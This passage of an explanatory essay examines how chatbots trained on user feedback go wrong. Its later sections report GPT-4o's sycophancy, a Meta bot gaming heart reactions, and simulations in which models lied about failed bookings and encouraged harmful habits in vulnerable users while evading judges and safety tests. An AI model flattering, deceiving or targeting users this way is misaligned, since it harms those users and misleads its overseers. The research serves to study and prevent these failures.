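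Meta trained several models to predict how a user would react to a response: whether they would carry on chatting within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or send written feedback. These predictions could have served as the reward. Nie and colleagues decided against it after finding four problems:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. A model trained on thumbs therefore learns to give long answers instead of asking.
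- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. Training would then reward flattery, the fault that OpenAI had found in an update to its GPT-4o model.
- The ratio of praise to complaint differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making pictures. A model can predict ratings by recognising the activity, without assessing the response.
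- A user who is already happy or annoyed may rate a response according to that mood.

The first of these is the reverse of Cursor's problem. Neither company's reward measured whether a clarifying question was worth asking. Cursor's made asking safe, which produced too many questions, while Meta's made asking unrewarding and would have produced too few.

Meta instead based its main reward on comparisons by trained annotators and gave behavioural predictions a smaller role. For each prompt taken from real conversations, a model writes several candidate responses. Software scores them, partly on predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuations, and keeps the best one for training if it is good enough. The predictions can therefore influence which examples the model learns to copy, but the model isn't trained directly to increase them.

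Annotators' judgements have limits too. The reward model that Meta trained on comparisons from user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, the highest win rate for any version. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, had scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Meta concluded that training had exploited the first model's errors, and it now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

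Two smaller experiments show how earlier conversations affect later versions. In the first, Meta trained the same model on prompts from its latest version's conversations and on prompts from older ones. The recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth, which supports Cursor's emphasis on fresh data. In the second, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't favour them. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the prompts contained earlier exchanges full of emojis and the model imitated them. A habit can therefore pass from one version to the next through the conversation logs, even when training doesn't reward it.

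Some newer assistants still learn from clicks on the suggestions they show. *InitGen* (2026) describes one that suggests things to do before the user has asked for anything and keeps updating on recent behaviour. Very active users supply much of its feedback, and when its developers adjusted the weights to account for how active each user was, the click-through rate rose by 5.7%.

### What users' replies contain

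A written reply can explain what was wrong with an answer, which a click or a thumbs-down can't. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains chats that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT models, and LMSYS contains chats from a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages. Most of it was negative, such as a correction, a rephrased request or a question about something missing.

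Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused. In LMSYS, some users praised the model to encourage it to go further. Training a model to repeat whatever earns praise would make it more likely to comply with such requests.

Liu and colleagues then tried to train on the feedback. They found complaints automatically and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to the original requests, either with or without seeing the complaint. Two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, learned from the new answers. For comparison, the researchers also applied KTO to the original responses, treating praise and complaints as ratings. These are the results for WildChat, where MT-Bench consists of short questions and WildBench of longer, more detailed ones:

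| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped on short questions and hurt on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely. Much of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model. The complaints were also hard to find. On full conversations, the researchers' detector caught only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

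*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, published in March 2026, reports better results with a method that needs neither a stronger model nor a feedback detector. It relies on the fact that a model can often correct itself once it has read the user's reply. For each token of its original answer, software computes the token's probability twice, with and without the reply in view:

advantage = log(probability with the reply / probability without it)

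Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user repeats that they wanted one word. Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, but gives it 0.03 once the complaint is in its context. The comma's advantage is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3, so training discourages the model from continuing past "YES". If the user had instead changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the two probabilities would be nearly equal and training would change the model little.

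The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Its score for following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0, its score on a knowledge test from 62.5 to 63.3, and its win rate on a general helpfulness test from 49.3 to 51.9. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller, and the score for mathematics and coding fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. The improvements are modest, but they came from ordinary chats that the model hadn't taken part in. The method can't distinguish a helpful correction from a reply that pushes the model towards bad behaviour.

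Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that studies such as Liu and colleagues' underrate feedback because of how they measure success. They took good responses to difficult prompts and had a model introduce a serious error into each one. In one case, it removed the condition from a database command, so that a command to delete inactive users would delete everyone. Other models then tried to improve the damaged responses, with or without a simulated user's feedback. The researchers did the same with real complaints from public conversations. The table shows how often the revised response dealt with the problem:

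| Model making the revision | Planted errors: no feedback | Planted errors: feedback | Real complaints: no feedback | Real complaints: feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger (Gemini 3 Flash) | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller (Qwen3-8B) | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

Next they selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback solved the problem, and asked a strong language model which revision was better. For real complaints, it chose the right one in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. Revisions made without feedback more often changed the style, and the judge seemed to favour those changes. Models were also worse at judging the problems they couldn't fix without help. Users may therefore supply information that models can't generate by criticising themselves, and automatic judges may tend to undervalue it.

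Some of Liu and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. On LMSYS, their automatic judge preferred the answer written with the complaint 48% of the time when it could see the complaint, but only 19% when it couldn't. The explanation works less well for the long questions in WildBench, where the judge could read detailed instructions and still marked the models down. The evidence from real complaints is also weaker than it appears in the table. A model that has read a complaint will naturally address it more often, and human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on whether it had. The results from planted errors are more reliable because the researchers knew the right answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only whether feedback improves the current response. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but haven't shown that it does.

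Their experiment gives a rough idea of how much more a written correction helps than a thumbs-down. On a smaller set of planted errors, explaining the fix raised the smaller model's success rate by about 32 percentage points, while telling it only that something was wrong raised the rate by about 10.

Before using the real complaints, the researchers had a model remove those that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, which were slightly more than half. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then added that it should be vegan. It would be useful for a chatbot to remember this about that user, but if a company pooled it with other users' feedback, the system would learn to give vegan recipes to everyone who asked for pasta.

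## Whose behaviour counts when users differ

The user who wanted vegan pasta said so, which let software set that request aside. But people rarely say how they differ from everyone else. A company that pools their feedback is in effect counting votes, and it needs a rule for weighing one person's wishes against another's. If nobody at the company chooses a rule, the training method applies one by default.

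### Some users have more votes than others

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot that can answer a common question with either A or B. In one month, 100 heavy users each send 20 signals about which answer they prefer, and the other 900 users send one each. Eighty percent of the heavy users prefer A, compared with 30% of the others.

| | People | Signals | People who prefer A | Signals for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
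| Heavy users | 100 | 2,000 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Light users | 900 | 900 | 270 | 270 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 2,900 | 350 (35%) | 1,870 (64%) |

The heavy users are 10% of the people but supply 69% of the data, so A gets 64% of the signals even though only 35% of the people prefer it. A method such as KTO moves a model towards the choice with the majority of signals, which here is A.

There is a case for this outcome if people send signals in proportion to how often they use the chatbot, because heavy users then also receive the answer 20 times as often, and A suits 64% of all uses. Maximising that percentage may be sensible in a coding tool. It is less sensible when the question is whether a symptom needs a doctor, because someone who asks once has as much at stake as someone who asks every day. The argument fails if heavy users press the thumbs button more often than others but don't use the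 chatbot more.

### How uneven participation is

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Liu and colleagues used for training. About 34% contained a request for fiction, including role-play and fan fiction. But 2% of the users who asked for fiction held more than 80% of those conversations. The researchers estimate that the log had about 10,000 users, so at most about 200 people produced over a quarter of the English conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1%.

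These figures are approximate because WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address. WildChat's users are also unusual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active ones. Copilot's activity was uneven too. Many people used it on a few days, while a smaller number used it on many.

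Heavy users of Copilot also wanted different things. They wrote more complex messages and brought more professional work. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 people for up to six months and found little sign that light users grow into heavy ones. People who became heavy users behaved differently from the start, and the differences between activity levels were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Today's heavy users therefore may not show what everyone will want later.

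Explicit feedback is also skewed. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The association was weak, and the survey recruited partly from AI forums, so it is limited evidence of how large the skew is among ordinary users. About a third of the 78 respondents who had never sent feedback didn't know they could.

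Posting is the most uneven activity. According to the Pew Research Center (2024), the most active quarter of US adults on TikTok made 98% of the public videos posted by US adults, and about half of all US adult users had never posted one. Watching is probably more even, since people who never post still watch. A recommender that learns from viewing would therefore draw on the behaviour of many more people than one that learns from posts or comments.

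### Why pooled comparisons rank by Borda count

Even if everyone sent the same number of signals, pooling them would lose information about how much each person cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what happens when a company trains one model on comparisons of answers from people with different wishes, without recording who made each comparison.

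The usual method gives each answer a score and assumes that the chance of *a* beating *b* depends on the difference between their scores. When users want different things, no single set of scores describes them all. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data and every pair equally likely to come up, the scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is an old voting rule:

Borda count of *a* = the average, over the other answers *b*, of the share of comparisons in which *a* beats *b*

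With only two answers, this is simple majority voting. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and its users can say whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather not. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of welfare when the chatbot mentions the grants, and the 20% with low incomes each gain 10. Mentioning the grants then raises average welfare by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units. But "mention" wins only 20% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out.

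More data wouldn't help. If the low-income students gained 2 units instead of 10, the average would be −0.4 and leaving the grants out would be right, but the comparisons would still split 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average from anonymous comparisons. But if the differences between users are like random noise that affects every answer equally, Borda count and average welfare generally give the same ranking.

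With three or more answers, Borda count can also favour one that few people feel strongly about. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths. The values come from the paper, and the Borda counts here assume that people always pick the summary they prefer.

| Summary | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Value to group 3 | Average value | Borda count |
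|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |

The medium summary wins because two of the three groups prefer it to either alternative, though only slightly. Shirali and colleagues criticise this as promoting mediocrity. Someone who cares most about the worst-off user might still prefer the medium summary, since it is the only one that leaves nobody with zero. Using the average also assumes that group 1's 4 is really four times group 3's 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues are also wary of the average because it gives full weight to the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

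The winner can also depend on which answers people happened to compare, which is harder to defend. Another of Shirali and colleagues' examples has three answers and two groups of users. Training favours the second answer when the third makes up 2% of the alternatives, but favours the first when the third makes up 4%, even though users' preferences stay the same. The researchers also tested 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, using preferences they had estimated for different political groups. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. On a live system, the company decides how often each answer appears, so it can change the result without meaning to.

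### What it takes to recover the average

A company could instead record which group each rater belongs to. Shirali and colleagues asked whether this would fix direct alignment methods such as DPO, which train the language model straight from comparisons, without a separate reward model. They assumed that someone from each group judges every pair of answers, which is far more feedback than any company could expect from its users.

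The company can then reach the model with the highest average welfare, but with more than three groups, any direct method that reliably does so has to ignore every comparison on which the groups disagree. If there were five groups, each independent of the others and equally likely to prefer either answer, all five would agree on only about 6% of comparisons. The company would discard the other 94% of its data, including everything about the disagreements it had set out to handle.

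The researchers tried such a method on a language model, with three simulated groups who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained model's ranking of responses matched the true average in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. Training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the models' scores avoids the waste, but the company has to train and store all those models.

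An easier option is to correct DPO approximately. The company then only needs to know when two judgements came from the same person, because such pairs show how much people's preferences vary. This takes much less information than knowing everyone's group, but the feedback still can't be fully anonymous.

### Pooling as a lottery

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model trained on pooled judgements keeps some randomness in its answers, its average effect on users is the same as that of a lottery. For each question, the lottery draws one of the people who judged it and follows that person's choice. The proof covers choices between two responses. It assumes that later questions resemble those in training and that a weighted list of features can describe what each person wants.

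In the example with A and B, each heavy user would hold 20 tickets and each light user one, so the chatbot would answer A 64% of the time. About 46% of people would get the answer they prefer on a given occasion. A chatbot that always gave the higher-scoring answer would always give A and please 35%. Siththaranjan and colleagues' result applies to this second kind of system. Always giving B would please 65%, but neither system would do this, because both rely on the same uneven tickets.

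Social choice theorists call such a lottery a random dictatorship if each person's chance of being drawn is the same for every question. Its advantage is that nobody gains by misstating what they want. But that holds only if people can't affect their own chances, and here users can raise theirs by sending more signals.

The lottery can also serve a minority with a lot at stake very badly, because it counts how many people are on each side, not how much they care. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that there is no limit to how far it can fall short of the best average welfare. They found nothing so extreme in four sets of real preferences, on kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas for self-driving cars and chatbot responses. Among the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data, some did worse under pooled training than if the model had picked between responses at random. Some also did worse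 than random when the researchers maximised average welfare, so knowing how much people care doesn't by itself protect everyone.

Their remedy is to set a floor below which no individual's welfare may fall. Mathematically, this amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise drop below it. In the chatbot data, the floor removed the worst outcomes but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. A small number of people accounted for most of that loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should decide how high the floor is.

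### Which groups lose out

Google's staff could spot the Rochester pub mistake because the company records users' locations. Logs rarely record income or ethnicity as clearly, so it is much harder to check whether a recommender serves poor or minority users worse. WildChat's records, for example, include an estimated region but no other information about who the person is.

One way round this is to define a minority by its behaviour. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does so using emotional support conversations in which the people seeking help rated the messages they received from one to five stars. It counts users who gave four or five stars more than 60% of the time as the majority, and the rest, who account for 18.6% of the conversations, as the minority. This reveals dissatisfaction that the average rating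 hides, but not the reasons for it. Some users in the minority may have wanted a different kind of support, and others may just have had an unhelpful supporter.

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes more direct evidence on chatbots, from a 2024 study in which different groups of people ranked models differently. Average scores did not show which models minority groups preferred, so a company that chose the model with the best average would have missed those preferences.

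Pooling could also turn a mild stereotype into a strong one. Suppose an image search shows people one male and one female surgeon, and 60% click the man. If the engine ranks pictures by those clicks, a 60% preference for men produces top results that are close to 100% men. Measuring how often this happens on real search engines would require an experiment that varied the pictures' order.

### What the remedies cost

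The obvious remedy is to give each person one vote. If each signal from a heavy user counts as a twentieth of a vote, B wins with 65%. This weighting makes the data less precise. If every signal were independent, the 2,900 signals would be about as informative as 1,100 equally weighted ones. The true loss is smaller, because 20 signals from one person mostly repeat each other. A bigger difficulty is knowing which signals came from the same person. Gupta and colleagues had to merge 12,947 internet addresses into about 10,000 probable users by looking for similar prompts from the same region. A company that requires accounts would find this easier, but it would have to record who said what.

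Reweighting by group works in a similar way. If a group makes up 10% of users but sends 1% of signals, the company can count each of the group's signals ten times. But 1% of 2,900 signals is only 29, and at ten times the weight, a few careless clicks could change the result. Users who send no signals are still not counted, whatever the weights.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping disagreement between raters instead of averaging it. Their method gives each answer a range of scores and lets engineers avoid answers that score very badly with some raters. They tested it on data collected under two sets of instructions, one asking raters for the more helpful response and the other for the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One version of the new method, with cautious scoring,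 cut this to 13.4%, but its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The disagreement came from the instructions, so the test doesn't show that the method would protect a minority of users.

A company can also train a separate model for each group of users. Each model then learns from less data, and someone has to decide how to divide the users. The groups can still be too broad, as they were for the Rochester pub.

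Personalisation takes this to its limit by treating each user as a separate group, but it leaves users some of the work of teaching the system what they value. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a recommender that maximises the time people spend. Suppose a user would spend 30 minutes on a tempting video and 10 on a useful one that she values more. If she always watches whichever one she is shown, the recommender will show her the tempting one. To change that, she has to turn it down more than two-thirds of the time, so that it yields less than 10 minutes on average, and she gives up some enjoyment each time she refuses.

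Other users make this harder. If many of them really prefer the tempting video, the recommender initially predicts that she does too, and she needs longer to show that she is different. In Shirali's model, only users who look far enough ahead find the effort worthwhile, and the rest end up with recommendations that serve the recommender's objective. A button that registers disinterest with an extra click makes it considerably easier for users to show what they prefer. These are theoretical results, and the model assumes that users plan their refusals carefully, which most people opening a video app probably don't.

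### Would paid raters do better?

The usual alternative to users' behaviour is a panel of paid raters, who are also a skewed group. Most respondents to the ChatGPT survey were young men, and *Constraining Participation* notes that other studies have found the same of contributors to human feedback datasets. The company also determines whose ratings count by choosing whom to hire.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* found that real conversations were more diverse than two widely used sets of annotated feedback. The WildChat users it studied also differed in the tone, level of expertise and amount of detail they wanted. Raters working from a fixed list of prompts would never see many of the requests users make, and a heavily skewed signal about a rare question may be better than none.

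On a common question, though, a small representative panel can be more accurate than a large log. Ten people chosen at random from the 1,000 chatbot users would produce a majority for B about 75% of the time, a majority for A less than 10% of the time, and otherwise a tie. The majority of the 2,900 signals is wrong every month. Paid raters are not a random sample of users, but a company could ask such a sample a few questions and use the replies to measure how skewed its log is. Even that sample would leave out people who tried the chatbot, found it useless and stopped using it.

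## When a system learns to flatter or deceive the users who rate it

Choosing the right users and weighting them fairly is not enough if the system can influence what they say. A chatbot trained to raise approval can earn a better rating by giving a better answer, but also by telling users what they want to hear or hiding something that would displease them.

Suppose a chatbot tries to book a flight and the booking software fails. If the chatbot reports the failure, 20% of users give it a thumbs-up. If it says the flight is booked, 80% do, because they rate the conversation before they discover the claim is false. Training then makes the false claim more likely, just as it would a better answer. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, as long as it sometimes makes the false claim by chance. Feedback is gameable if a system can improve it by means that harm or deceive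 the user who gives it. When the feedback is also pooled across users, approval from those who were deceived makes the model more likely to deceive others.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them when it shouldn't. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

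OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI thinks that in combination they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

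In testing, the update generally did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. They therefore partly measured what training had just rewarded, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to pass.

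### Hearts and goodbyes

An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of user ratings much better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages. They chose hearts because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so they trained a separate model to predict which responses would. They then randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to the three versions.

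| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on annotators' judgements. The 28% rise amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, a small gain for a clear loss of helpfulness.

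The chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over because people often send a heart to close a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as average to get one. In one example, the chatbot replied to a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, the effect that Nie and colleagues wanted to avoid in Meta's chat characters.

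The experiment is good evidence that training on real users' reactions can produce behaviour, such as needless goodbyes, that earns reactions without helping anyone. These goodbyes are an obvious nuisance, but the experiment doesn't show that a model would go as far as lying.

### Lies and vulnerable users in simulations

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far such training could go by using simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose makers had trained it to be safe, and put it in four settings:

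| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants approval for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
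| Politics | The user's question reveals a political view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the model held a batch of short conversations. Another language model, usually a second copy of Llama, played the user and scored the responses from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the model with KTO, the method for learning from single ratings, and used the new version in the next round.

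Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling habit who was thinking of selling the pharmacy's medicine to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. This is unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would rather hear a hard truth. So Williams and colleagues made most of the users sensible and left a minority who were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them and give everyone else decent advice.

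Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and honest advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 3 and honest advice 8. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone honest advice averages 7.92, and giving everyone encouragement averages 3.12. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving the rest honest advice averages 8.02, so training favours that. A company watching the average would hardly notice the gain of 0.1 points.

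In the main experiment, the model could read in the user's profile that the user was gullible. It also learned to target vulnerable users without such an explicit cue, when the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart from their later replies. It made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

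### Two remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round. This had little effect on the model's behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. The tests were also poor at detecting targeted harm, since a model that mistreated only the vulnerable 2% of users scored about the same as the original.

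The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking if they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. This was harder for the judge to recognise as harmful. In therapy conversations, the judge removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that were left.

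Reading the model's reasoning might not have revealed the problem either. When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

These results come from conversations between language models. The booking tool failed every time, and the simulated users who took harmful advice went on to have a good experience, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because a tiny minority of users giving such feedback would be enough to produce the behaviour. Llama-3-8B is also small and, by late 2026, old. The researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, which are also old but have up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A stronger model would probably be better at recognising vulnerable users, but its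 safety training might also be harder to undo, and the experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

### How much flattery comes from feedback

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that it is too simple to blame sycophancy on human feedback in general, as many researchers have. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models and found that most of it was present before preference tuning began. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons (three models on three tests), by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models had mostly acquired it from ordinary text and from the example answers that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions.

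Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, agree only in part. They found that models trained only on ordinary text largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, saw such models often abandon correct answers. The two groups measured the behaviour differently, which may explain the disagreement. Yao and colleagues did find the behaviour in every later version they tested, including those whose only further training was on example answers.

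People choosing between responses also favour agreement less than one might expect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the responses were in three large collections of human choices. They took into account whether the user was right, since agreeing with a correct claim isn't flattery. In most cases the chosen and rejected responses were equally agreeable, or nearly so. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between chatbots, the chosen response was more agreeable in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%.

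The gap was much wider where flattery does the most harm. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or a conflict with another person, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to study differences in values, annotators from five countries favoured the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. Of the three collections, Arena most resembles feedback from ordinary users.

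So a model can become sycophantic without any users rating it, and fixing that means changing the earlier stages of training. But neither study of training stages tested what happens when a company then trains the model on live ratings, as OpenAI and Meta did. Meta's experiment with hearts is more relevant to that question.

### Changing who the users are

A system can also improve its score by changing its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Suppose its accuracy is 90% for half its users and 60% for the other half, for an average of 75%. If its articles drive the second half away, its average rises to 90%, even though it predicts no one's clicks any better. It could also make the remaining users more predictable by narrowing their interests.

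Whether a system exploits this depends on how engineers train it. An ordinary training step uses only the error in the current prediction, so it can't reward a recommendation for its effect on next week's users. Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A recommender that has made its own users more predictable scores higher, so the loop copies it.

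In a small news simulation, the outer loop made the recommenders more accurate, but it also changed the mix of users faster and shifted their interests further. The researchers had built such shifts into the simulation, so the result shows only that the choice of training method can enlarge them. They tried to remove the incentive to influence users by moving recommenders between separate groups of users, so that none would benefit from its own influence. This worked in two simpler tests but failed in the news simulation.

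Companies run something like this outer loop when they test successive versions on users and keep whichever does best, as Meta does with its chat characters. The winning version can be one that influences users, even if no engineer intended that. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a similar risk, "preference laundering", in chatbots that adapt to individuals. Long use could gradually shift what people want towards what suits the system's objectives.

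### What people click and what they say they want

Even when a system leaves its users unchanged, their behaviour may be a poor guide to what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the difference between the two on Twitter in February 2023. At the time, Twitter's algorithm chose tweets largely by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger or otherwise engage. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

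The table shows how much the tweets the algorithm selected differ from the newest ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much tweets normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
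| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Yet users barely preferred its choices overall, and they liked its political choices less than a plain list of new tweets. The comparison list came from accounts users had chosen to follow, so whom they followed can't by itself explain the extra anger.

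Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted. The re-ranked tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The re-ranking had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform choosing from all its tweets might do better. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall.

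Asking people what they want therefore corrects for some of their impulsive clicks, but it can't correct for a wish to be agreed with. A thumbs-up is also a stated preference, and OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used to train GPT-4o.

### Whether users notice

Some evidence supports Jackson and colleagues' argument that complaints from real users make such tricks hard to sustain. Users' reactions helped OpenAI recognise GPT-4o's flattery within days of the release. Williams and colleagues concede that people would probably discover lies about bookings eventually. But complaints can only correct a harm that users notice and connect to the chatbot.

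Experiments on personal advice test a harm that is harder to see. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Compared with the non-sycophantic group, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The other person in the conflict, who might have received an apology, cannot rate the chatbot's responses.

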